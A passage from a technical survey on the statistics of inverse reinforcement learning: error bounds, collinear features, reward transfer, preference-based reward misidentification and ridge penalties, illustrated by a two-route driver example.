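Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a lower bound on the error of any estimator. The bound holds in every neighbourhood, however small, of any weight vector at which H has only positive eigenvalues. Once n is large enough, every estimator has a curvature-weighted error of at least cβd/n, with probability at least one half, for some true weights in that neighbourhood. Knowing the weights roughly in advance therefore does not improve the rate.

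The proof places at least 8^d weight vectors in a small region around the starting point. They are far enough apart that an estimator with an error below the lower bound would identify the true one. But the policies they produce are so similar that n demonstrations do not contain enough information to identify it. The constant c in the proof is about 0.00014, and the average error in large samples is βd/n, about 6,900 times the lower bound. The theorem therefore establishes how the error scales with d and n, but gives only a loose bound on its size.

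The upper and lower bounds match, up to logarithmic factors, when the expert is soft-optimal and both the dynamics and the start are deterministic. The lower bound also holds for random dynamics, but there the upper bound for the min-max fit can be much larger. For a soft-optimal expert, the effective dimension is

d* = βd + tr(Σ_dyn H⁻¹),

where Σ_dyn is the covariance of the feature return due to luck. In the traffic jam example, where the time weight is the only unknown, d* is 8.6 instead of 1, so the min-max fit needs 8.6 times as many trips as maximum likelihood for the same precision.

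If the model is correct, the effective dimension of maximum likelihood is d for any dynamics, in units where no factor of β appears. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that a similar analysis of maximum likelihood could close the gap, but leave the proof to future work. The proof would have to account for curvature that varies from sample to sample.

### From weighted error to plain distance

An analyst who wants to interpret the weights needs a bound on plain distance. Since the curvature is at least λ in every direction,

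‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ (ŵ − w*)·H(ŵ − w*)/λ.

Applying this to the theorem gives a squared distance of at most order

d* log(1/δ)/(nλ),

plus a term in 1/(λ²n²) that is usually no larger once n exceeds the minimum. If d* stays the same, halving the smallest eigenvalue doubles the number of demonstrations this bound requires.

Dividing by λ treats the whole error as if it lay along the weakest direction. With deterministic dynamics, a fixed start and a soft-optimal expert, the average squared distance in large samples is

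(β/n)(1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λ_d),

where λ₁ to λ_d are the eigenvalues of H. Suppose there are 20 weights, one eigenvalue is 0.01 and the other nineteen are 1. The sum in brackets is 119, while d/λ is 2,000, so the bound is too large by a factor of about 17 even before its constants and logarithm.

The factor of 1/λ is unavoidable, however. Suppose the analyst already knew the weights exactly in every direction except the weakest. Only one number would be left to estimate, so the lower-bound argument would apply with d = 1 and curvature λ, and the squared distance would still be at least of order β/(nλ) with probability one half. No method can guarantee a smaller error without that knowledge. The upper and lower bounds on plain distance therefore agree on n and λ under deterministic dynamics, but they may differ by a factor of d and a logarithm.

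With random dynamics, a small λ can also increase the effective dimension of the min-max fit, which may be as large as F²/λ. In the two-route example with random traffic (a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes on every trip), the effective dimension is 6 if the savings in time and distance are unrelated and about 203 if their correlation is 0.99.

### Sample sizes for the two-route driver

For planning, the standard error is more useful than the theorem. To estimate weight k with a standard error of s by maximum likelihood, an analyst needs about

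n = β(H⁻¹)_kk/s²

demonstrations, where (H⁻¹)_kk is the k-th diagonal entry of H⁻¹. In the two-route example this comes to 4/(s²(1 − r²)), where r is the correlation between the savings. The table uses s = 0.1:

| Correlation r | Smallest eigenvalue λ | Choices needed | Choices needed by the min-max fit with random traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 2,100 | 46,000 |
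| 0.99 | 0.0025 | 20,100 | 4.1 million |
| 0.999 | 0.00025 | 200,100 | 400 million |

The last column is for the weight on time and assumes the same traffic as above.

A driver who makes two trips a day would need about 27 years to make 20,100 choices, and about 270 years to make 200,100. Even then, the standard error would be as large as the true weight on distance, and the estimated weight would have the wrong sign in 16% of samples. Halving the standard error to 0.05 would take four times as many choices. By contrast, 1,000 choices reduce the average KL divergence of the maximum likelihood fit to about 0.001 at every correlation in the table.

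The theorem's guarantees require many more choices than these figures suggest. With the constants from the proof, 95% confidence and savings of at most three standard deviations, the minimum sample size without traffic is about 10,600 choices at r = 0 and 1.1 million at r = 0.99. The version without a minimum applies to 20,100 choices at r = 0.99, but it only limits the plain distance to 9.9. That bound is uninformative because two weight vectors of length at most 1 are never more than 2 apart. The typical distance is about 0.14.

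An analyst can often estimate H before collecting many demonstrations, because H depends mainly on how the available options differ. For the two routes, a record of travel times and distances is enough, as long as the driver doesn't choose one route far more often than the other. If the expert has strong preferences, a pilot sample can provide rough choice probabilities.

### Learning every compatible reward

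Some researchers want to find every reward that could explain the expert's behaviour. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) proved in *Reward Compatibility* that this can take at least as many observations of the expert as there are states, even when the rewards and dynamics are linear in a few known features.

The proof uses a problem with one decision, S possible states and two actions. The single feature equals 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so there is only one weight, which is restricted to between −1 and 1. The expert is exactly optimal. If it takes the first action in every state, any weight from 0 to 1 is compatible. If it takes the second action in one state and the first in all the others, the only compatible weight is 0, because the expert must be indifferent between the actions. An algorithm that has seen only the first action, and has not observed the expert in every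 state, cannot tell whether the compatible weights are all those from 0 to 1 or only 0.

A soft-optimal expert would avoid this difficulty because the same weight would govern the choices in every state, so the analyst could pool them. For a weight near zero, about 400 choices would give a standard error of 0.1, regardless of the number of states. The two models can also give very different estimates from the same record. If the expert took the second action in one state out of 1,000, exact optimality would imply a weight of zero. A soft-optimal model without the limits on the weight would estimate it at log 999, or 6.9, because it allows for occasional exceptions to a strong preference.

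Lazzati and colleagues extend the result to experts whose suboptimality lies within a known range. The result assumes linear rewards, as the bounds on weight error do, but it concerns an entire set of rewards and does not involve small eigenvalues. That set can change abruptly when the expert's policy changes in one state.

As an alternative, they propose to measure how compatible a single reward is with the expert, by the amount of reward the expert loses relative to the best policy for that reward:

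J*(w) − w·φ_E.

This is the min-max loss with unlimited data and a temperature of zero. In the example with the exceptional state, a weight of 1 has a loss of only 1/S when all states are equally likely, so the exception hardly matters. For linear models, the algorithm needs on the order of T⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² samples from the environment, where T is the number of steps and ε is the tolerated error. That figure covers learning the dynamics and does not depend on the number of states. However, a reward of zero everywhere is compatible with any behaviour.

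### Estimating a reward function

One can also choose a single reward from the compatible ones and estimate it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) starts from Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's formula for the rewards that explain a soft-optimal expert. It chooses the formula's arbitrary function ψ to minimize the average squared reward, weighting each state and action by how often the expert produces them. The resulting reward is unique, but it may not be the expert's actual reward.

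The method first estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then calculates the corresponding reward. The data are N steps from one long trajectory. Successive steps depend on each other, so the error bound includes the *mixing time* τ, roughly how long it takes until the state of the process barely depends on where it started. If a limited number of parameters describes the policy well, the average squared error in the reward falls as τ/N, up to logarithmic factors. Calculating the reward does not magnify the error in the logarithm of the policy, because the calculation is an orthogonal projection.

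This bound has the same 1/N rate as the theorem on curvature-weighted error, and in both, differences that the expert's behaviour hardly reveals add little to the measured error. A small error in the reward function can therefore accompany a large error in the weights. At a correlation of 0.99, changing the weights from (0.9, −0.5) to (0.3, 0.1) typically changes the reward difference between the two routes by only 0.085. To recover separate weights from the estimated reward, an analyst would have to regress it on the features, and the small variance along the weak direction would magnify the error again.

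Without a short list of features or parameters, the error falls more slowly. Belomestny and colleagues consider experts whose action values are smooth functions of an m-dimensional state, with smoothness q (roughly the number of derivatives). The squared error then falls as N^(−2q/(2q+m)), up to logarithmic factors. For q = 2 and m = 4 this is 1/√N, so halving the squared error takes four times as many steps. With m = 12, it takes 16 times as many. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent for a related problem in which ψ is fixed in advance. A linear reward avoids this dependence on the dimension of the state, but assumes that the analyst has chosen the right features.

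In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead use the average of a bounded set of compatible rewards as the representative and estimate it from demonstrations alone. Different rules for choosing a representative generally lead to different rewards, so estimating one of them precisely does not show precisely what the expert values.

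### Weights from pairwise comparisons

The bound closest to the one for demonstrations comes from research on human feedback, in which people compare pairs of options and an algorithm infers a reward from their answers. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume the same logistic choice rule as in the two-route example. Let x_i be the difference in features between the options in comparison i, and let Σ_D be the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the n comparisons. If the comparisons identify the weights, then with probability at least 1 − δ

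(ŵ − w)·Σ_D(ŵ − w) ≤ C(d + log(1/δ))/(κ²n),

where κ = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)) and M is the product of the largest permitted lengths of the weight and feature vectors.

The two-route driver's choices are pairwise comparisons, so this result applies to them directly. The matrix H in the earlier theorem weights each comparison by p(1 − p), so lopsided choices count for less. Σ_D counts all comparisons equally, and the bound uses κ to allow for the worst case. If M is 5, κ is 0.0066 and the bound is about 1,400 times larger than if every choice were at even odds. But an analyst can calculate Σ_D as soon as the pairs are known, without estimating the weights.

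We again convert the bound to plain distance by dividing by the smallest eigenvalue, this time of Σ_D. For the two routes, this eigenvalue is 1 − r, which is 0.01 when the correlation r is 0.99.

Zhu and colleagues also show that a small weighted error does not guarantee a good policy. In their four-action example, the analyst estimates the weights by maximum likelihood and then always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. The average loss relative to the best action is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above 1. In general, an action that rarely appears in the data can have a badly overestimated reward, and a policy that maximises the estimate will tend to select it.

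Their remedy scores each policy by the lowest reward that any plausible weight vector would give it. In the four-action problem, the loss then shrinks as 1/√n. More generally, the loss is at most of order Λ√(d/n) when κ is fixed, and they prove a lower bound of the same order. Λ is the length of Σ_D^(−1/2) times the difference between the best policy's average features and a reference point that the analyst chooses.

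Λ depends on the direction of the feature difference between the best policy and the reference point, as well as on the smallest eigenvalue. Suppose time and distance have a correlation of 0.99, and the best policy saves equal amounts of both relative to the reference point, measured in standard deviations. If it instead saved time but increased distance, with a feature difference of the same length, Λ would be about 14 times larger, and the same guarantee would require about 200 times as many comparisons.

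## What imprecise weights do to prediction, transfer and interpretation

A weight is hard to estimate when the expert's behaviour hardly depends on it. Under a few conditions, an error in such a weight therefore has little effect on predictions of the same expert's behaviour in the same environment. The error does matter when an analyst applies the weights in a new environment, interprets them as a description of the expert, or has an algorithm maximise the reward they define.

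### The case that imprecision is harmless

The average KL divergence of d/(2n) given earlier, for a correct model with d weights, makes this argument precise. With deterministic dynamics, the covariance of the estimated weights is βH⁻¹/n, and averaging half the curvature-weighted error, divided by β, gives

tr(HH⁻¹)/(2n) = d/(2n).

If one eigenvector has a hundredth of the curvature of another, the squared error along it is a hundred times larger, but each unit of that error adds only a hundredth as much to the prediction loss. Every eigenvector therefore adds the same amount, 1/(2n).

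The driver's 1,000 choices therefore give an average divergence of 0.001 at any correlation. By comparison, a model that gives each route a 50% probability every day has a divergence of 0.020 at a correlation of 0.99. An app that recommended the route with the higher estimated reward would pick the one with the lower true reward on about 4% of days, and on most of those days the two routes would be almost equally good.

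Zhang and Ringh found the same pattern in linear-quadratic control. They generated 500 random systems with three state variables and one control, and recovered the cost matrix of each from noiseless data. Some recovered matrices were far from the true ones, but the feedback gains were close to correct, and the predicted motion of the system was generally even closer. They conclude the estimates are good enough to predict the agents' behaviour.

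However, a correct model is not enough for the argument to hold. When the dynamics are random, chance outcomes affect the min-max fit as well as choices, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give its average divergence as d*/(2βn), where d* is the effective dimension. With random traffic and a correlation of 0.99, d* is about 203, so the divergence after 1,000 choices is about 0.10. This is five times the coin toss's divergence, on the same roads that supplied the data. Maximum likelihood would still achieve a divergence of 0.001.

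Zhang and Ringh also tested each cost matrix only on the system that produced it. In the earlier two-variable example, cost matrices that had led to almost the same controls would lead to different behaviour if the system were changed so that the control pushed only the first variable instead of both equally.

### Predictions on a new map

Suppose the driver moves to a city where the savings in time and distance have the same spread as before but are unrelated. The driver's weights are the same, and the analyst uses the estimates from the old city. The covariance of the error still depends on the old curvature matrix H, but the cost of an error now depends on the new one, H_new. The average divergence becomes

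tr(H_new H⁻¹)/(2n).

H_new has 1/4 in each diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, and the diagonal entries of H⁻¹ are 4/(1 − r²). The trace is therefore 2/(1 − r²), which is 100.5 at r = 0.99, and the divergence after 1,000 choices is 0.050. The average error in behaviour is 50 times larger than in the old city, although the weights are exactly the same. (The quadratic approximation slightly overstates the cost of errors this large.)

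The table gives the average divergence for several new cities:

| Correlation in the new city | Weights from a city with r = 0.99 | Weights from a city with r = 0 | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.013 |

Weights from the city with unrelated savings predict well everywhere, but those from the city with correlated savings predict worse than a coin toss once the correlation falls to 0.5. If savings were unrelated in the new city, the app's choice would differ from the one the true weights favor on about 27% of days. To predict as well as a coin toss there, the analyst would need about 4,000 choices from the old city, and about 50,000 to reduce the divergence to 0.001.

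Testing on trips from the old city, even held-out ones, would not reveal this problem, because those trips have the same correlation as the ones used for fitting. But the analyst can calculate the trace in advance, using only the estimated H and a record of how the options differ in the new city.

### Bounds on transfer

Villin and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for longer tasks. For each new set of dynamics, they divide its curvature along every direction by the total curvature that the demonstrations have provided, and call the largest ratio g. Once the demonstrations have provided enough information in every identifiable direction, the reward and entropy that the fitted policy loses under the new dynamics are at most of order

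g × (squared radius of a confidence region for the weights).

In the two-route example, the total curvature from 1,000 choices at r = 0.99 is 2.5 in the weakest direction. The new city's curvature is 0.25, so g is 0.1, compared with 0.001 in the old city. The bound shows which environments are risky, but its constants are too large for planning. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 94 units of reward, while the average loss is 0.05.

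The curvature from the old environment can also be zero in a direction that matters in the new one. Villin and colleagues' result for unseen dynamics therefore has two terms. The first is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The second is a bias that does not shrink with more demonstrations and is proportional to the new dynamics' largest curvature along any direction the demonstrations could not identify.

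Suppose the old city has no tolls, and toll differences in the new one have a standard deviation of $1. If the analyst leaves the toll weight at zero when it is really 0.5 per dollar, the divergence in the new city includes

½ × ¼ × 0.5² = 0.031

from tolls, however many trips the driver makes in the old city. The 0.050 from time and distance would fall to 0.005 with 10,000 choices and to 0.0005 with 100,000.

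A little toll variation in the old city can make predictions in the new city worse than no variation would. If toll differences in the old city had a standard deviation of 10 cents, the toll weight would be identifiable, with a standard error of 0.63 after 1,000 choices. Error in that weight would add an average of ½ × ¼ × 0.63², or 0.050, to the divergence in the new city, so an analyst who ignored tolls would predict better than one who estimated the weight.

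Villin and colleagues gave the learner 100 demonstrations in environments with 20 states and five actions, then measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. In one group of tests, rewards transferred poorly between any two of the ten training environments. A reward learned from one of these environments had a worst-case loss of 0.18, compared with 0.03 for a reward learned by rotating through all ten. Copying the expert's policy from a single environment did better than the single-environment reward, with a loss of 0.15. When the training environments were equivalent, all the methods performed about equally well.

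In Villin and colleagues' experiments, the losses from a single environment levelled off as demonstrations accumulated, which points to bias rather than sampling error. They used a separate feature for every state and action, and one environment cannot identify a reward that flexible. With few features, sampling error would matter more in the weight directions that the demonstrations constrain only weakly.

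In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study transfer from one source environment to one target. The obvious method estimates the reward in the source, then treats it as known when solving the target problem. Any error left over from fitting the source equations enters the target reward directly. Hao and colleagues instead solve the source and target equations together, which removes the first-order effect of that error. Errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment remain.

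Their guarantees also require the source data to cover the states and actions that the best target policy uses. The bound weakens as those states and actions become rarer in the source data. The main analysis assumes the expert's policy is known, so it leaves out the sampling noise in the expert's choices, which makes weak directions imprecise in the driver example. An extension covers policies estimated from demonstrations.

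Hao and colleagues tested the two-step method and the joint method, which solves the equations together, on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions, using 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. At the lowest target temperature, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in the target state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss from following the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the joint method had a reward error of 18.6, against 5.6 for the two-step method, yet its policy performed as well as the better of the other two. Hao and colleagues trace the larger error to the estimates for giving no treatment, the baseline from which they calculate every reward. The overall size of a reward error is therefore a poor guide to how well the reward transfers, because some errors hardly affect the choice between actions in the target.

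### Reading individual weights

An analyst may want to know what the driver cares about without planning to apply the result to a new city. The weight on time measures how much more attractive a route would become if it saved more time but no more distance. At a correlation of 0.99, the driver almost never faces such a choice, so this weight is estimated imprecisely, although other quantities can still be estimated precisely from the same data.

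Any combination of weights c·w has an approximate 95% interval of

c·ŵ ± 1.96 √(β c·H⁻¹c/n).

With random dynamics and a min-max fit, H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹ replaces βH⁻¹. If the estimates from 1,000 choices happened to equal the true weights, the intervals at r = 0.99 would be:

| What the analyst reports | Combination | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Value of saving 1.5 minutes | w₁ | 0.30 ± 0.88 |
| Value of saving 1 km | w₂ | 0.10 ± 0.88 |
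| Value of saving both | w₁ + w₂ | 0.40 ± 0.12 |
| Value of saving 1.5 minutes by driving 1 km further | w₁ − w₂ | 0.20 ± 1.75 |

An analyst can safely report the combinations of weights along which the recorded options varied a lot. For a prediction about one new pair of routes, c is the difference x between them, so the analyst can use the same formula to check whether the record supports that prediction. The interval is useful when one route is both quicker and shorter than the other, but not when one is quicker and the other is shorter.

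The formula applies to combinations chosen in advance. An analyst who searches for interesting combinations after seeing the estimates needs a region that covers all of them at once, such as the ellipsoid

(ŵ − w)·H(ŵ − w) ≤ βq/n,

where q is the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. For two weights q is 5.99, which widens every interval by a quarter. Villin and colleagues prove a version of this ellipsoid that is valid for finite samples, with much larger constants.

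If only a few choices are informative, the symmetric interval can be badly wrong, as it was for the driver who always avoided gravel. Fixing c·w at a series of values and refitting the other weights each time gives a better interval. The 95% interval contains the values at which the total log-likelihood is within 1.92 of its maximum, and it may have no upper limit.

The exchange rate between distance and time, w₂/w₁, does not depend on the temperature, but it can be imprecise too. To find its interval, the analyst can test each candidate ratio ρ by checking whether the interval for w₂ − ρw₁ contains zero. With the estimates in the table, this test rejects only ratios between about −1.65 and −0.68, so the driver might value a kilometre ten times as much as 1.5 minutes, or a tenth as much.

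Comparing two people combines the errors of two fits. For two drivers with identical weights and 1,000 recorded choices each at r = 0.99, the difference between their estimated time weights has a standard error of 0.63, twice the size of the true weight. In about 38% of such pairs, one driver would appear to like saving time and the other to dislike it. A report on individual drivers could easily present these estimation errors as differences in personality.

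Combining the features solves this only for drivers who face similar roads. If the analyst drops distance from the model, the time weight becomes about 0.3 + 0.1r. Two identical drivers would then have weights of 0.40 in a city where r is 0.99 and 0.30 in a city where r is zero, and more data would make this false difference look more certain. Temperature can cause a similar error. If the analyst assumes the same temperature for two drivers, the one who chooses more consistently gets larger estimated weights on every feature.

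These intervals cover only sampling error, not error from a missing feature or a wrong choice rule. Claiming that the driver does not care about distance requires an interval that is narrow and centred near zero, not just one that includes zero.

### Maximising an estimated reward

Predictions of behaviour on a new map use whatever options the map happens to offer. An optimiser searches for the option with the highest estimated reward and tends to pick one whose reward is overestimated, as in Zhu and colleagues' four-action example.

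Suppose a fit at r = 0.99 gives weights of (−0.3, 0.7) instead of the true (0.3, 0.1). The sum of the weights is correct, and the 1,000 choices provide only very weak evidence against the estimate. A planner may pick any difference x from the driver's current route whose length is at most 5 standard deviations. The best x under the estimated weights points in the same direction as those weights, and makes the trip about three minutes slower and 4.6 km shorter. The estimated gain is 3.8 units of reward, but the driver is worse off by 0.13. The best route within the same limit would have gained the driver 1.6.

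On the old map, the gap between the two savings has a standard deviation of 0.14. The planner's route has a gap of 6.6, which is 46 standard deviations from what the driver usually sees. A wider search would increase both the expected gain and the actual loss in proportion to the search limit.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) documented failures of this kind in simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They labeled pairs of trajectories with preferences based on a known true reward, then learned each reward from those preferences. They used the logistic choice rule from the driver example, but with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. The trajectories came from a trained policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, so they ranged from skilled to aimless.

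The learner received every feature that the true reward needed, along with some *distractors*, features that the true reward ignored. Tien and colleagues trained on 52,326 comparisons and tested on 1,770 others. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
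|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy higher than the successful one. For reaching, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. The training algorithm had therefore optimized the learned reward, and the policies failed because that reward was wrong.

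The reaching arm folded up and spun because its learned reward gave a small positive weight to speed. The true reward depended only on distance to the target and effort, but fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. The weight on speed hardly affected comparisons within the range of that data, so test accuracy stayed high, but an arm spinning much faster than any in the data could collect a very large score. Performance improved greatly when the researchers removed the distractors and worsened almost in proportion to the number they left in.

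Noise in the preferences had a similar effect. With some noisy data sets, test accuracy was as high as with perfect preferences, but the policies were much worse. The rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward on the training trajectories and further from it on the states the trained policies visited. A weighted sum with weak directions would behave the same way.

The number of comparisons also makes the data look more varied than they were. There are 52,326 ways to pair 324 trajectories, just as the 1,770 test comparisons are all the possible pairs of 60 trajectories. Comparing the same trajectories repeatedly adds no new combinations of features.

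Collinearity does not explain every failure in these experiments. The feeding robot's true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, but its learned reward favoured a low signed difference. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where the two measures agree, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the head. Removing distractor features did not help, because the signed difference was a relevant feature. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, but the agent exploited the penalty too and performed even worse.

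### Spurious correlation and collinearity

Researchers often call such failures *spurious correlation*, meaning that the learned reward relies on a feature that accompanies good behaviour but is not a reason for it. Collinearity can cause this, but so can other faults, and the effect of more data depends on the cause.

If the model is correct and the features are near-collinear, the estimated weight on a distractor is wrong in any one sample but zero on average, and its error shrinks as the number of observed choices grows. If the correlation is perfect, no amount of data can separate the two features, and how the weight is divided between them depends on the starting point or the details of the fitting method. If the model is wrong, the estimate may be biased, with the distractor keeping a nonzero weight even with unlimited data.

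Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, deliberately made size and colour perfectly correlated. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which always had the same colour within each task. When the researchers swapped the colours, the accuracy of a standard reward model on the task of picking up the cube fell from 98% to 54%, close to guessing. With camera images as input, it fell from 83% to 17%, so the model was mostly following colour. The size of the drop varied by task, and accuracy on pushing the larger cube fell only from 100% to 99%.

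Increasing comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the two baseline methods in that test, as the theory predicts for a direction with no curvature. Adding a stated reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", did help, and with 2,000 comparisons the best version of this method reached 91% on the picking task after the colour swap.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) focus on bias in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of responses. They identify two ways for a distractor, such as length, to gain weight that more data from the same source will not remove. Preferred responses may have more of the distractor on average, or the distractor may be correlated with the features that people value. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) adds that cancelling the average difference leaves the effect of the correlation in place.

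However, neither mechanism produces a lasting bias unless something else is also wrong, such as a missing feature, a measurement error or a nonlinear reward. If the choices follow the logistic rule exactly and the model includes every valued feature, the two effects cancel at the minimum of the loss, and the distractor's weight tends to zero.

Collinearity magnifies such faults, as it did with the recording errors in the two-route example, and can make a distractor look important. Suppose a driver cares only about time, with a weight of 0.4 per standard deviation, and the recorded time savings contain random errors of about 9 seconds. With unlimited data, the estimated weight on distance converges to 0.003 if r is 0.5. If r is 0.99, the estimates converge to about 0.27 for time and 0.13 for distance, so distance looks about half as important as time.

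To tell variance from bias, an analyst can split the demonstrations into two halves and fit the model to each. If the estimates differ widely along a weak direction, sampling error is the likely cause. If they agree but predict badly once the correlation changes, the error probably comes from the model. This check can miss a perfect correlation, because two fits that start from the same point may divide the weight in the same arbitrary way. The analyst should therefore look for zero eigenvalues in H first.

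## Ridge penalties and other shrinkage

When two features are nearly collinear, a fit often gives them large weights of opposite sign that almost cancel, such as 0.9 on time and −0.5 on distance. A common remedy is to penalize large weights in the fitting loss, which pulls the estimates towards zero, most strongly in the directions the demonstrations constrain least. The shrunken estimates can be much closer to the true weights or much further away, depending on how large the true weights are in those directions.

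### Ridge regression and its extension to choices

Hoerl and Kennard (1970) wrote *Ridge Regression* for people who fit a linear formula to data from a process they want to control. When the inputs were correlated, least squares often gave coefficients that were too large or had the wrong sign. Analysts then either used the formula as a black box or dropped some of the inputs. Hoerl and Kennard objected that users of a black box will interpret its coefficients even when told not to, and that dropping an input leaves no guidance on how to set it.

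Their method adds a *ridge penalty*, k times the sum of squared coefficients, to the squared error. They proved that some positive k always gives a lower expected squared error in the coefficients than least squares. Any positive k below σ²/a² achieves this, where σ² is the noise variance and a is the largest component of the true coefficient vector along any eigenvector. The analyst does not know a, so the theorem guarantees that a good k exists without identifying it.

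Schaefer, Roi and Wolfe (1984), in *A ridge logistic estimator*, extended the method to yes-or-no outcomes. Blagus and Goeman (2020), in *Mean squared error of ridge estimators in logistic regression*, summarise the result as showing that some penalties beat maximum likelihood if the sample is large and the predictors are collinear enough. In their own analysis of predicted probabilities with categorical predictors, they found that a little shrinkage always helps, but any fixed amount is too much for some true values.

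The usual model of choice among more than two options has separate coefficients for each option and fixes those of one reference option at zero, so the effect of a penalty depends on which option the analyst picks as the reference. Zahid and Tutz (2009), in *Ridge Estimation for Multinomial Logit Models with Symmetric Side Constraints*, removed this dependence by penalising all the options symmetrically. The problem does not arise in IRL with a linear reward, because the same weights apply to every option.

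They also ran simulations with three options and ten predictors. With 100 observations and correlations of 0.9, the penalty reduced the mean squared error in the coefficients from 133 to 7.0, and the error in the predicted probabilities from 0.079 to 0.039. The gains were smaller with uncorrelated predictors, where the coefficient error fell from 3.6 to 2.2 and the probability error from 0.074 to 0.062.

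These results look better than they are because the true coefficients were small. Setting all of them to zero would have given a squared error of 4, lower than 7.0. The penalty was also unreliable in small samples. With 30 observations and correlations of 0.9, it reduced the error by a factor of about 35 in a typical data set, but a few very bad fits raised the average error from 827 to 1,008.

Månsson, Shukur and Kibria (2018), in *Performance of some ridge regression estimators for the multinomial logit model*, compared several formulas for choosing k. The error increased with the number of predictors and the correlation between them, but fell as the sample grew, even when the correlation was high.

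### Adding the penalty to the IRL loss

For inverse reinforcement learning, the penalised loss is

L̂(w) + (k/2)|w|².

The min-max loss is convex, and the penalty adds k to its curvature in every direction. The penalised loss therefore has exactly one minimum, at finite weights, even when the curvature matrix H has zero eigenvalues or the data are separated. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) obtains this property for linear rewards by penalising distance from a prior weight vector instead of from zero.

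Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's limit on the length of the weight vector has a similar effect. If the best fit exceeds the limit, the limited fit equals a ridge fit for some k; otherwise, nothing changes. Jensen and Ramirez (2008), in *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, dispute Hoerl and Kennard's version of this claim for vectors of a fixed length, but for an upper limit and a convex loss, the equivalence follows from the standard conditions for a minimum.

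At the penalised minimum the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel. Using the same approximation as for the standard errors,

H(ŵ − w*) + kŵ ≈ φ̂ − φ_E,

which rearranges to

ŵ ≈ (H + kI)⁻¹(Hw* + φ̂ − φ_E).

Take an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h, and let a be the component of the true weights along it. With deterministic dynamics, a fixed start, a soft-optimal expert and a temperature of 1, the sampling error φ̂ − φ_E has a variance of h/n in this direction. The estimate therefore has

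- an average of a × h/(h + k),
- a variance of h/(n(h + k)²),
- a squared bias of (k/(h + k))² × a².

The expected squared error is the variance plus the squared bias. It is smallest at k = 1/(na²), which does not depend on h. The curvature determines how much a penalty can reduce the error, but the best penalty size depends on the unknown true weights.

With random dynamics, chance outcomes add to the variance of the min-max fit, and this added variance is also divided by (h + k)² instead of h². In the two-route example with random traffic and a correlation of 0.99, setting k to 0.01 reduces the standard error of the time weight from 6.4 to 1.3, which is still more than four times the weight.

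### Two drivers who behave alike

Take the driver's 1,000 choices at a correlation of 0.99, without traffic. The eigenvalues of H are 0.4975 for raising both weights together and 0.0025 for raising one and lowering the other. The true weights (0.3, 0.1) have squared components of 0.08 and 0.02 in these directions. With k = 0.01, the errors are:

| Direction | Share of the true component kept | Variance | Squared bias | Variance without penalty |
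|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | 98% | 0.002 | 0.00003 | 0.002 |
| Difference of weights | 20% | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

The total squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.03. The estimates average about (0.22, 0.18), and the chance that either weight has the wrong sign falls from about two-thirds to 4%.

Suppose instead that the driver's true weights are (1.3, −0.9), so the driver is in more of a hurry but enjoys driving further. The weights have the same sum as before, and the predicted probabilities usually differ from the original driver's by only about three percentage points. The variance is also unchanged, but the component of the weights in the weak direction now has a square of 2.42. The penalty removes 80% of that component, which gives a squared bias of 0.8² × 2.42 = 1.55 and raises the total squared error from 0.40 to 1.57.

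The estimates for this driver average (0.42, −0.02). The weight on distance has the wrong sign in about 40% of samples with the penalty, compared with about 2% without it. The 1,000 choices contained some evidence that this driver likes distance, but the penalty suppressed most of it.

Even for the original driver, the penalty does not help establish whether time or distance matters more. It multiplies both the estimated difference between the weights and the standard error of that difference by 0.2, so distance still appears to matter more than time in 41% of samples, the same as without the penalty. The penalty adds no information about the driver. It reduced the error because it assumes that the weights are small and similar, and the true weights happened to be so.

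The result also depends on how the analyst scales the features. A toll measured in cents has a weight a hundred times smaller than the same toll measured in dollars, so the penalty barely shrinks it.

### Equivalence to a Gaussian prior

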